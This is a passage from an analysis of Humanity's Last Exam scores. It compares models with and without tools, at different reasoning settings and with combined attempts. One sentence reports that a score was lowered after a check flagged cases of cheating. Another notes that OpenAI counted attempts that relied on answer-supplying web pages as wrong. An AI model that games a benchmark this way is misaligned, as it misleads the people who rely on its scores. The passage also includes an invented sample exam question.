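| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 39.8 |

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives the figures for o3 and GPT-5, both at the "high" setting. When o3 launched, OpenAI tested it on an older version of the exam, so the August figure is better for comparison. Google ran Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro at "high", Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 at "max", and OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 at "xhigh". These are each model's top settings, so the scores are close to the best each could do in one attempt. The scores exclude the Deep Think, Heavy and Pro versions, which use more computation on each question.

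The largest increase came between August and November 2025, when the best score rose by 12 points, a third of the total gain since o1. The 0.6-point difference between Grok 4 and GPT-5 could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.4, the newest model in the table, scored 4.6 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is more than chance would explain. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, but no model in the table came close by then without tools and with one attempt per question.

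Developers attribute the gains to different things. OpenAI credited o3's gains to a further tenfold increase in computation for both reinforcement learning and reasoning at test time. xAI said that it had scaled up reinforcement learning for Grok 4 to about the level of pretraining and had extended the training problems well beyond mathematics and code. Google credited Gemini 2.5 Pro's results to a better base model and better post-training. Developers disclosed much less about training when they announced the later models in the table.

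OpenAI attributed GPT-5's performance to greater efficiency. Its *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that the model outperformed o3 with 50% to 80% fewer output tokens on several kinds of task. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025) found the opposite on a set of eight tests that includes HLE, where GPT-5 at "high" used 82 million tokens and o3 used 50 million. Both findings can be correct if OpenAI's comparison includes lower settings, at which GPT-5 can match o3 with much less text. But GPT-5 scored 24.8% on HLE at "high", where it probably wrote more than o3 did, so its lead of 4.6 points may be due partly to longer reasoning as well as to better reasoning.

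### The organisers' test of reasoning length

The organisers looked for a link between length and accuracy in six reasoning models: OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, the Pro and Flash versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, and the Opus and Sonnet versions of Anthropic's Claude 4. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, they sorted the replies into groups by the number of output tokens, with each group covering lengths about twice those of the group before, and calculated the accuracy in each. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of length:

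accuracy ≈ a + b × log₂(output tokens)

Here b is the number of points gained each time the length doubles. Going from 512 tokens to 1,024 would add as much accuracy as going from 8,192 to 16,384, although the second step takes sixteen times as many extra tokens. The trend held up to about 16,384 (2¹⁴) tokens, and accuracy fell beyond that.

The organisers concluded that a larger reasoning budget is not always optimal. That may be true, but this test is weak evidence for it because nobody set a budget. Each model reasoned until it stopped on its own, and models tend to reason for longer when a question is hard.

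For example, suppose a model writes about 8,000 tokens on moderately hard questions and gets 30% of them right. On very hard questions, it would get 5% right if it stopped at 8,000 tokens, but it continues to 32,000 and gets 10%. Accuracy then appears to fall from 30% at 8,000 tokens to 10% at 32,000, even though the extra reasoning doubled the model's accuracy on the very hard questions.

Other research supports this reading. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared models with people on 160 problems that involved finding the best explanation for a set of facts. The smaller gpt-oss model wrote more on the problems that took people longer. On the hardest third, its accuracy was 69.2% at high effort (36 problems correct) and 53.8% at low effort (28 correct). On the easiest third, high effort did not significantly improve accuracy.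 In *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, both gpt-oss models did better at higher effort settings but also wrote more on the questions they got wrong. A chart of accuracy against length could therefore slope downwards even for a model that benefits from reasoning longer.

Output limits could add to the fall. If a model reaches its limit before it states a final answer, the judge model records "None" and marks the reply wrong. Such replies would all be among the longest.

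In mathematics, too, accuracy doesn't have to decline after 16,384 tokens. The smaller gpt-oss model solved about 92% of the problems on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school pupils, while writing an average of more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem. This result doesn't carry over directly to HLE, whose questions are harder and more varied.

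The rising part of the organisers' curve has the same weakness as the falling part. If models write more on mathematics than on history and also do better at mathematics, longer replies will be more accurate on average even if length has no effect on accuracy. Measuring the effect of length requires giving the same model the same questions and changing only how much it reasons.

### One model at several settings

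OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. The user chooses a level by putting a phrase such as "Reasoning: low" in the model's instructions, and OpenAI trained the models to write longer chains at higher levels. The model itself stays the same, so it has the same stored knowledge, and the same exposure to any leaked questions, at every level. These are the tool-free scores on HLE:

| Reasoning level | gpt-oss-120b (%) | gpt-oss-20b (%) |
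|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Medium | 8.6 | 7.0 |
| High | 14.9 | 10.9 |

From the low to the high setting, the larger model gained 9.7 points and the smaller one 6.7. On the text-only subset, the margin of error on the larger model's gain would be about 1.8 points. Even that margin is probably too wide. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) points out that in tests of this kind all the settings share the same questions, so comparing results question by question detects smaller differences than comparing two separate margins.

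Longer reasoning raised these models' scores by a factor of 2.6 to 2.9. It also made up for a large difference in size. The smaller model, with 20.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), scored 10.9% at high effort, while the larger, with 116.8 billion, scored 8.6% at medium effort.

The gains on HLE also grew with each step. The larger model gained 3.4 points from low to medium and 6.3 from medium to high. On the 2024 AIME, the first step added more than the second (24.1 points against 15.4) because the model then had few problems left to solve. Nothing in the HLE results suggests that gpt-oss had reached the point where more reasoning stops helping. OpenAI describes the returns on most tasks as roughly log-linear, which agrees with the rising part of the organisers' curve. But its chart of accuracy against length covers only AIME and GPQA, a set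 of graduate-level science questions, so it doesn't show how many points each doubling of reasoning length adds on HLE.

Artificial Analysis made a similar but less detailed comparison for GPT-5 at four settings. The model's average over the eight tests was 44 at "minimal", 64 at "low", 67 at "medium" and 68 at "high". The highest setting used 23 times as many tokens as the lowest, but 20 of the 24 points gained came between "minimal" and "low". GPT-5.6-luna, a later OpenAI model, also made most of its gain at the first step on one set of tasks in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, scoring 64.0% with no reasoning, 81.8% at low effort and 90.0% at the highest.

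Such averages probably understate how much the upper settings raise HLE scores, since easier tests leave less room to improve. The average for GPT-5 at "minimal" was close to that of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model without reasoning training that scored 5.4% on HLE. If the two were also about equal on HLE, reasoning would account for nearly 20 of GPT-5's 24.8 points. That is a guess from an average over eight tests, but it is consistent with the gpt-oss results, where moving from the low to the high setting accounted for about two-thirds of the larger model's top score.

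Among newer models, moving to the highest reasoning setting can add very little to the score. Claude Opus 5 gained half a point between its two highest settings in August 2026. The benefit of longer reasoning presumably levels off at some length, which differs from model to model.

### Gains by subject and answer format

Phan and colleagues published results by subject for the early models. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the text-only subset.

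| Subject | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.3 | 7.4 | 9.1 | 18.6 |
| Physics | 1.5 | 6.9 | 5.4 | 15.3 |
| Biology and medicine | 5.0 | 8.1 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| Computer science and AI | 0.9 | 8.4 | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Chemistry | 2.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Humanities and social science | 2.6 | 8.8 | 10.4 | 5.2 |
| Engineering | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.5 | 6.5 |
| Other | 2.3 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 6.9 |

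The reasoning model o1 scored higher in every subject than GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training. Its accuracy in mathematics was 5.1 points higher, a smaller gain than in chemistry, computer science or the humanities. The early benefit of reasoning was therefore quite broad, although the organisers had screened the questions against both models, which may have reduced the differences between subjects.

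DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini allow a cleaner comparison because neither was used to screen the questions. o3-mini leads by 4.9 points, almost entirely because of two subjects. It scores 9.5 points higher in mathematics, which makes up 41% of the exam and so contributes 3.9 points to the lead. Physics contributes another 0.9. In the other six subjects, o3-mini's gains and losses roughly cancel.

In the humanities, however, DeepSeek-R1 scored higher, with 10.4% to o3-mini's 5.2%. The subset has only about 190 humanities questions, so the gap is about ten answers and just within the margin of error. One would still expect R1 to do better here, given the models' sizes. DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, while o3-mini is one of OpenAI's small models. A small model can be very good at derivations but has less room to store facts about obscure texts and customs.

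Gemini 3.1 Pro almost certainly improved on o1 in other subjects as well as mathematics. On the full set, o1 correctly answered 7.4% of the mathematics questions and about 8.4% of the others. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had only matched o1 in the other subjects, which make up 59% of the exam, they would have contributed 5.0 points to its 44.4% score. It would then have needed to answer 96% of the mathematics questions correctly to get the remaining 39.4 points, which is very unlikely in an exam with some wrong reference answers. This calculation doesn't show which other subjects it improved in or by how much.

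The organisers found that models did better on multiple-choice questions, where guessing helps, than on exact-answer questions. Eliminating bad options cannot explain all of the later gains, however, because multiple-choice questions make up only 24% of the exam. Even if Gemini 3.1 Pro had answered all of them correctly, it would have needed another 20.4 points from the exact-answer questions, or 27% of them. Even if all of o1's correct answers had been to exact-answer questions, it would have got only 10.5% of those right. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on exact-answer questions was therefore at least two and a half times o1's, and probably considerably higher.

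### Better reasoning or wider knowledge

OpenAI's 2025 models differ in how much they know and how well they reason, so comparing them can roughly separate the two causes. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, is a fair measure of stored knowledge when models answer without web access. Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web* collects these scores. For reasoning, OpenAI published tool-free results on both HLE and the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), another contest for school pupils.

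| Model | HLE (%) | HMMT 2025 (%) | SimpleQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.8 | 93.3 | 55 |
| o3 | 20.2 | 81.7 | 54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.7 | 87.8 | 22 |
| o4-mini | 14.7 | 85.0 | 24 |
| GPT-5 nano | 8.7 | 75.6 | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 (no reasoning training) | 5.4 | 28.9 | – |

GPT-5 and o3 answer almost the same share of SimpleQA's factual questions correctly, but GPT-5 does better at mathematics and scores 4.6 points higher on HLE. Wider knowledge can explain little of that difference, unless GPT-5 gained specialist knowledge that SimpleQA doesn't test.

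Knowledge matters a great deal in the comparison between o3 and GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini, the smaller model, beats o3 on the mathematics benchmarks HMMT, AIME and the much harder FrontierMath. If HLE tested only reasoning, GPT-5 mini should have outscored o3 on it too. It scored 3.5 points lower, a gap well outside the margin of error, and it recalls fewer than half as many facts.

Good reasoning can nevertheless make up for much missing knowledge. GPT-4o scores 44% on SimpleQA, twice GPT-5 mini's score, but only 2.7% on HLE. Screening lowered GPT-4o's HLE score, but GPT-4.1, which was not used in the screening, still scores only 5.4%, less than a third of GPT-5 mini's score.

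GPT-5 mini scores 11.3 points higher than GPT-4.1, and GPT-5 scores 8.1 points higher than GPT-5 mini. The first gain may come from better reasoning and the second partly from greater knowledge. GPT-5 also reasons somewhat better than GPT-5 mini, so knowledge alone probably accounts for less than 8.1 points.

The two causes also reinforce each other, so their effects cannot be separated exactly. The larger gpt-oss model led the smaller one on HLE by 1.0 point at low effort and by 4.0 points at high effort. Extra time helps a model more if it knows the relevant theorem, and reasoning well helps it use the facts it has. Reasoning may also help with plain recall. The version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers scores 55% on SimpleQA, against 46% for the version that answers at once, although the two are separate models and may differ in other ways.

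The largest jump in the developers' HLE scores, from 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (June version) to 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, is also the hardest to explain. Google's scores for the same two models on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of the factual test, rose from 54.5% to 72.1%. Gemini 3 Pro thus had much wider knowledge than its predecessor as well as newer reasoning training, and Google did not disclose the size of either model. Running Gemini 3 Pro at its lowest reasoning setting would give an idea of how much it could answer mostly from knowledge, but the launch figures are for the highest setting only.

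In HLE-Diamond, the newer selection of 1,000 questions, half the questions test mainly reasoning and half mainly knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*. Separate scores for the two halves would show directly which kind of question a new model had improved on.

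## Web search and code execution

Web search lets a model look up facts that it didn't learn in training, and code execution lets it do calculations that would be slow and unreliable in words. Among systems that used both tools and answered each question once, the top score on HLE rose from 26.6% in February 2025 to 53.0% a year later. Leading models from mid-2025 onwards usually scored 7 to 17 points higher with tools than without them.

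### How a model uses tools

A language model only produces text, so a second program has to run its searches and code. The developer lists the available tools in the model's instructions. To use one, the model writes a request, such as a search query or a few lines of Python, in a fixed format. The second program pauses the model, carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model reasons about the result, then makes another request or writes its final answer.

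xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) includes an example of this loop. A user asked the model to find a popular post about a crazy word puzzle involving legs. Grok 4 first searched the social network X for "viral word puzzle about legs". The results mentioned puzzle 756 of Connections, a New York Times word game, in which four words ended with the sounds of "toe", "calf", "knee" and "shin". Grok 4 then searched for the puzzle number, for the four body parts and for posts with many likes. After seven searches and about a minute of reasoning, it described the post it thought the user meant. The first query didn't find the post, but its results gave the model better words to search for.

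Developers teach models to search and run code with the same kind of reinforcement learning that they use for reasoning. Each attempt includes queries and code, so training also makes the queries and code that led to correct answers more likely. OpenAI trained its first research agent on hard browsing tasks. *Introducing deep research* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the agent learned to plan a multi-step search and to backtrack when necessary. The agent took 5 to 30 minutes per request. On OpenAI's internal tasks, it succeeded more often when it could make more tool calls, so a model's score with tools depends partly on how long it may keep searching.

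Long web pages also fill the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with tools, the system condensed its earlier work every 50,000 tokens and could use up to three million tokens in total, according to an online summary of Anthropic's results. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* lists a similar run with a limit of one million tokens. Each developer chooses its own search system, limits and judge model.

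### One question for search and one for code

Here is an invented question in the style of HLE's humanities section, though easier than most real ones: "The last speaker of an extinct Romance language from the Adriatic coast died in an explosion. How many years later did the linguist who had interviewed him publish a two-volume study of the language?"

A search for the explosion leads to Tuone Udaina, the last speaker of Dalmatian, who died in June 1898. Pages about Udaina name the linguist, Matteo Bartoli. A second search, for Bartoli's publications, finds *Das Dalmatische*, which appeared in two volumes in 1906. The answer is 1906 − 1898, or 8. An Italian edition came out in 2000, so a model that relied on that edition's library record would answer 102.

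A model without tools must have learned both dates in pretraining, while a model with search has to work out what to look for, choose the right edition and subtract. The answer itself doesn't have to appear on any page, so a question like this could satisfy HLE's rule against searchable answers.

Code helps with a different kind of question, such as how many subsets of the whole numbers from 1 to 20 have a sum divisible by 5 (counting the empty set, whose sum is 0). A short program can check all 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, subsets within seconds and find the answer, 209,728.

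Without code, the model needs a mathematical idea. One is to consider the polynomial

(1 + x)(1 + x²)(1 + x³) … (1 + x²⁰)

Multiplying it out gives a sum of powers of x, and the number in front of xˢ is the number of subsets whose sum is s. There are five complex numbers whose fifth power is 1. Averaging the polynomial's values at those five numbers cancels every term except those where s is a multiple of 5, which leaves the count that the question asks for. At x = 1, the polynomial equals 2²⁰. At each of the other four numbers, every block of five consecutive factors multiplies to 2, and there are four blocks, so the polynomial equals 2⁴, or 16. Hence:

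(1,048,576 + 4 × 16) / 5 = 209,728

Both methods earn the same mark, although the first requires only simple programming. Code can help even when a question covers infinitely many cases, because the model can compute the first few, spot a pattern and submit it without proving it.

### Tool-using scores on the full set

Zoom maintains the most convenient list of tool-using scores. It links each score to the developer's own report and separates results on the full set from those on the text-only subset. But Zoom also ranks its own system on the list, and that system's score of 53.0% was higher than every earlier entry when Zoom announced it in December 2025. Some of the dates are also wrong. For example, the list dates GPT-5 to 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, instead of 7 August.

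The table below corrects the dates. It leaves out systems that combine several attempts or models.

| Release | System | Tool-using accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | OpenAI deep research (3,000-question version) | 26.6 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 38.6 |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 41.6 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 35.2 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 45.8 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 45.5 |
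| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 50.2 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.4 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 52.1 |

Most of these figures match the developers' announcements. OpenAI published the scores for deep research, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* lists the scores for both Gemini models. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reported the Grok 4 score that xAI presented at a launch event. The figures for Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 rely on Zoom's list, though Wizwand's *Multi-domain Knowledge and Reasoning on HLE (official)* has the same number for GPT-5.

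Anthropic (2026) lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 53.1% to 53.0% on 17 February, after an improved check flagged three more cases of cheating. Zoom's list still showed 53.1% in July 2026.

OpenAI announced the deep research score in a table alongside models without tools, the best of which was o3-mini with 13.0%. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI recently joined the AI research assistant trend* called the comparison "somewhat unfair" for that reason. OpenAI had built deep research on a version of o3, which later scored 20.2% without tools, so about half of the 13.6-point lead probably came from the stronger model rather than the tools.

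Five months later, Grok 4 scored 12 points higher than deep research, and ChatGPT agent 15 points higher. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes a model with its own virtual computer, including a visual browser, a text browser and a terminal for running programs. The agent could download a file, process it in the terminal and view the output in the browser while keeping the context of the task.

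Newer models don't always score higher with tools. GPT-5 came out three weeks after ChatGPT agent and scored 6.4 points lower with tools, a gap far larger than chance would explain. The agent may have had better tools or more training in browsing.

Differences between the latest systems are much smaller. The four systems released between January and March 2026 scored within 2.8 points of one another, which is about the margin of error on the difference between two models scoring near 50% on 2,500 questions. Their order could easily be due to chance.

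### What tools add to the same model

Testing the same model with and without tools gives a better measure of the tools' effect, because the model's stored knowledge stays the same. The last column below shows the gain divided by the percentage of questions the model missed without tools. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, missed 60.0% without tools and gained 13.0 points with them, or 22% of what it had missed.

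| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) | Gain as a share of missed questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 4.1 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 25.4 | 38.6 | 13.2 | 18 |
| GPT-5 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 10.4 | 14 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 25.7 | 42.7 | 17.0 | 23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5 | 45.8 | 8.3 | 13 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 34.5 | 45.5 | 11.0 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0 | 53.0 | 13.0 | 22 |
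| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.2 | 49.0 | 15.8 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4 | 51.4 | 7.0 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8 | 52.1 | 12.3 | 20 |

All of these gains are larger than chance would explain. They are net gains, since a misleading web page can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The two runs may differ in other ways as well. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) took HLE results from Scale's leaderboard, which has only tool-free scores, so the tool-using score must come from another run. (This also confirms that the 37.52 row on Scale's board belongs to Gemini 3 Pro.)

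The gap between scores with and without tools didn't narrow steadily as models improved. For OpenAI's models, it was 10.4 points for GPT-5, 17.0 for GPT-5.1, 11.0 for GPT-5.2 and 12.3 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) shows that the tool-free score rose by 8.8 points from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, while the tool-using score rose by only 2.8. OpenAI ran GPT-5.2 at a higher reasoning setting, and it could probably answer without tools many of the questions for which GPT-5.1 had needed them.

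This overlap also appears among models released at about the same time. Of the four from February and March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest without tools and gained the least from them, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest and gained the most. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was 11.2 points without tools and 4.0 points with them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from first place to third when tools were allowed. Anthropic announced in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the model led all other frontier models on HLE. Two weeks later, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed it without tools but not with them.

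A shrinking gap would not necessarily mean that tools had become less useful. Let p be a model's tool-free accuracy and r the share of missed questions that it gains with tools. Then:

gain = r × (1 − p)

If r stays at 20%, a model that scores 25% without tools gains 15 points with them, while one that scores 57% gains 8.6 because it has fewer wrong answers to correct. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, fits this pattern. It scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, a gain of 7.9 points, or 18% of the questions it had missed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* reports a gain of only 5.0 points for the Deep Think mode. But a version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro that LLM Reference listed in October 2026 still gained 17.3 points, going from 42.7% to 60.0%.

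These pairs also show that most of the rise in scores since the first tests came from improvements that the models show even without tools. With tools, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 45.0 points above o1's 8.0%, and the tools account for 13.0 of those points, or 29%. The share is 28% for GPT-5.4 and 16% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The announcements combine search and code in one score, so it is hard to tell which matters more. Search probably matters more, since HLE's reviewers marked down questions whose only difficulty was a long calculation. Reasoning models also calculate well without code, and GPT-5.2 solved every problem on the 2025 AIME that way. Python raised GPT-5.2's score only from 79.5% to 80.4% on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with images, but from 82.1% to 88.7% on a test of reading scientific charts. HLE contains far more mathematics than either test, so code may help more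 on HLE than these figures suggest.

### Open-weight models and the text-only subset

Many open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, don't accept images, so Zoom lists text-only scores in a separate table. These are some of the single-attempt results with tools:

| Release | Open-weight model | Text-only accuracy with tools (%) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | MiniMax-M2 | 31.8 |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 44.9 |
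| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.8 |
| December 2025 | GLM 4.7 | 42.8 |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 51.8 |
| February 2026 | GLM 5 | 50.4 |

All six come from Chinese companies. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 44.9% on the questions without images, while ChatGPT agent scored 41.6% on the full exam. If Kimi K2 Thinking had been tested on the full exam and missed every question with an image, it would have scored 38.8%. The two published scores don't show which system was better on text.

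Kimi K2.5, which accepts images, scored 51.8% on the text-only set (about 1,118 of 2,158 questions) and 50.2% on the full set (1,255 of 2,500). If both scores come from the same run, the model answered about 137 of the 342 image questions correctly, or 40%, which is why its full-set score is lower.

The table in Wizwand's *Expert-level Reasoning on Humanity's Last Exam 2,158 text-only* lists GLM 5 at 50.4%, just above Kimi K2.5 at 50.2%, but GLM 5's score is for the text-only questions and Kimi K2.5's is for the full set. On the text-only questions, Kimi K2.5 scores 51.8%, which is 1.6 points higher than its full-set score and puts it 1.4 points ahead of GLM 5.

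First place in that table is doubtful too. Seed 2.0 Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, scored 54.2% on the text-only questions, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.1% on the full set. Claude's text-only score would be higher than Seed's if it answered fewer than about 45% of the image questions correctly, which is quite possible, since Kimi K2.5 answered about 40% of them correctly.

The two scores are much further apart for some systems. Grok 4 Heavy, which combines several attempts at each question, scored 50.7% on the text-only questions and 44.4% on the full set. If the test conditions were otherwise the same, it answered only about 5% of the image questions correctly.

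Tools may be particularly valuable to open-weight models. Kimi K2.5 scored 24.37% without tools in Scale's evaluation, apparently on the text-only subset, and 27 points higher with tools in another evaluator's test. Published scores for GPT-5.2 may differ by about seven points. Even if the change of evaluator accounted for that much of Kimi K2.5's gain, tools would still have added around 20 points.

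Even very small models can do well with search. MiroThinker, a family of research agents from MiroMind AI, scored 21.5% on the text-only questions with 8 billion parameters, 33.4% with 30 billion and 37.7% with 72 billion. The smallest version's score was close to the 20.2% that o3 got on the full set without tools. Search evidently makes up for much of the knowledge that a small model can't store. But the largest version scored 16 points higher than the smallest with access to the same web, so finding an answer also depends heavily on the model.

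### Does search defeat the purpose of the exam?

The organisers required questions to be "non-searchable", as Live Science put it, and this largely worked, at least against the systems of early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 still missed 47% of the questions when it could use search and code execution.

Better searching alone doesn't seem to solve the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.9% on BrowseComp, an OpenAI test of finding obscure information on the web, up from 59.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. Yet tools added slightly less to its HLE score, 7.0 points compared with 8.3. GPT-5.2 also scored higher than GPT-5.1 on BrowseComp, 65.8% to 50.8%, and gained less from tools on HLE. If most of the missed questions had only required finding an obscure fact, the gains would probably have grown.

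Some questions are searchable all the same. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI used a second model to look for pages whose main purpose was to supply the exact answer, and counted attempts that used them as wrong. Most of these attempts involved problems whose exact solutions were on several websites that had nothing to do with HLE. Such questions should not have passed the organisers' rule, but a contributor can hardly check the whole web, and solutions may appear after a question has entered the exam. (Copies of HLE's own answers online are a separate problem.)

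OpenAI allowed the agent to use manuals, scholarly papers and other sources that a diligent person might consult, even if they contained the answer. This seems reasonable, since a zoologist who looks up a bone in an anatomical monograph is doing research, and the result is useful to whoever asked. The model must identify the right term, find a reliable source and apply it to the question. Models clearly differ in their ability to do this. Tools added 4.1 points to o3's score and, seven months later, 17.0 to GPT-5.1's. More useful pages may have appeared online in that time, but better use of the tools more likely explains most of the difference.

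Even so, search changes what HLE measures. Without tools, the question about Dalmatian tests whether a model has learned the history of a small field, but with search it tests whether the model can find and compare two dates. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reflects this by listing HLE under "Agentic search", next to BrowseComp. A score with tools is a better guide to how well a complete system can answer difficult questions for a user, but a much weaker guide to the model's own expertise. Comparing it with the tool-free scores of January 2025 exaggerates how much the models have improved.

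Scores with tools are also harder to reproduce. OpenAI warns in *Introducing GPT‑5.4* that its BrowseComp results for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 come from different dates, and that the difference between them reflects changes in the search system and the internet as well as the model. The same must be true of HLE scores with web search. If a model is still available years later, an evaluator can repeat its tool-free test with the same questions and settings, but can't repeat its searches on the web as it was in March 2026.

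## Many attempts and many models on one question

A language model often gives different answers when asked the same question several times, and a developer can combine them into one. Between July 2025 and March 2026, versions of models that worked this way and used tools scored 2 to 7 points higher on HLE than the standard versions. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, reached 58.7%, the highest score until then. The exam's organisers had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. Whether they did depends largely on whether such systems count.

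### Three ways to combine answers

The judge model grades only one final answer per question, no matter how many attempts a system makes. Developers call this pass@1. A more generous measure, pass@8, counts a question as solved if any of eight attempts is right. Google DeepMind used pass@8 for a set of physics problems but pass@1 for HLE.

The simplest method is a majority vote. The system runs the model several times and submits the most common answer. Whether this helps depends on how the wrong answers are distributed.

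Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, and no two of its wrong answers are the same. With eight attempts, the chance that all are wrong is 0.6⁸, or 1.7%. The chance that exactly one is right is 8 × 0.4 × 0.6⁷, or 9.0%. In the remaining 89.4% of cases, at least two attempts give the right answer, which wins the vote because no wrong answer appears twice. When only one attempt is right, all eight answers tie, and a random choice is right one time in eight, which adds another 1.1 percentage points. The vote is therefore right 90.5% of the time.

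Suppose that on another question the model has a 20% chance of being right and a 50% chance of giving one particular wrong answer, with the remaining 30% spread across other answers. Eight attempts will produce about four copies of the common wrong answer and one or two of the right one. The right answer then has only a 14.5% chance of winning.

| Attempts | Chance that the vote is right, wrong answers scattered (%) | Chance that the vote is right, one common wrong answer (%) |
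|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 20.0 |
| 3 | 49.6 | 18.2 |
| 8 | 90.5 | 14.5 |

With more attempts, the first column approaches 100% and the second approaches zero. A vote selects the model's most common answer, which is not always right. Attempts probably often repeat the same wrong answer on HLE, because the organisers kept questions that strong models had got wrong. In the earlier example about Dalmatian, a library record for the Italian edition could mislead most of a model's attempts. Wrong answers are also more likely to coincide on multiple-choice questions, which have only a few options.

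A second method is to have a model read all the attempts and pick the best answer or write a new one. In the example with the common wrong answer, at least one of eight attempts is right 83.2% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸). A model that always picked the right answer when one was present would therefore score 83.2%, compared with 14.5% for a vote. Even if it picked the right answer in only a quarter of those cases, it would do better than a single attempt. The model can also combine correct steps from different attempts. But if it favours the common wrong answer, as the vote does, it will do no better than the vote.

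The third method is to send the question to models from several companies and have them check one another's answers. Models with different training are less likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose three models each have a 20% chance of being right and a 50% chance of giving a particular wrong answer, which is different for each model. If they make equal numbers of attempts, the right answer makes up 20% of the total and each common wrong answer only 16.7%. The right answer is then the most common overall, even though each model's own most common answer is wrong.

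### Heavy, Pro and Deep Think

xAI, OpenAI, Moonshot AI and Google all sell or publish versions of their models that use more than one line of reasoning, but only Moonshot has given the number of attempts. In Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, the company explains that the Heavy mode runs eight attempts at once and then has the model reflect on all eight and produce a final answer. In the HLE test with tools, a single attempt could take up to 120 steps, so eight could take 960. The Heavy mode therefore costs at least eight times as much as one attempt.

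xAI describes Grok 4 Heavy as several independent agents that work in parallel and then compare their results, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*. An illustration in xAI's announcement has three agents working for ten minutes, though the tested system may have used a different number. Subscribers paid $300 a month for it, as Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reported.

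OpenAI attributes GPT-5 Pro's results to longer reasoning and "parallel test-time compute", meaning extra computation on several attempts while the model answers. GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro probably work in a similar way, though OpenAI's announcements of them don't describe the method. Google's Deep Think also explores several hypotheses at once, according to *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025).

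The table compares each of these versions with the same developer's standard model. All scores are with tools, and all except Kimi's are for the full set.

| Release | Version with combined attempts | Accuracy (%) | Standard model (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Grok 4 Heavy | 44.4 | 38.6 | 5.8 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 42.0 | 35.2 | 6.8 |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking Heavy (text-only subset) | 51.0 | 44.9 | 6.1 |
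| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 50.0 | 45.5 | 4.5 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 53.4 | 51.4 | 2.0 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 58.7 | 52.1 | 6.6 |

The scores for GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and Deep Think are in the developers' tables. Scientific American reported the 44.4% for Grok 4 Heavy after xAI's launch event, and Stark Insider (2025) transcribed the 42.0% for GPT-5 Pro from OpenAI's chart. NVIDIA's *Kimi K2 Thinking* lists the 51.0%.

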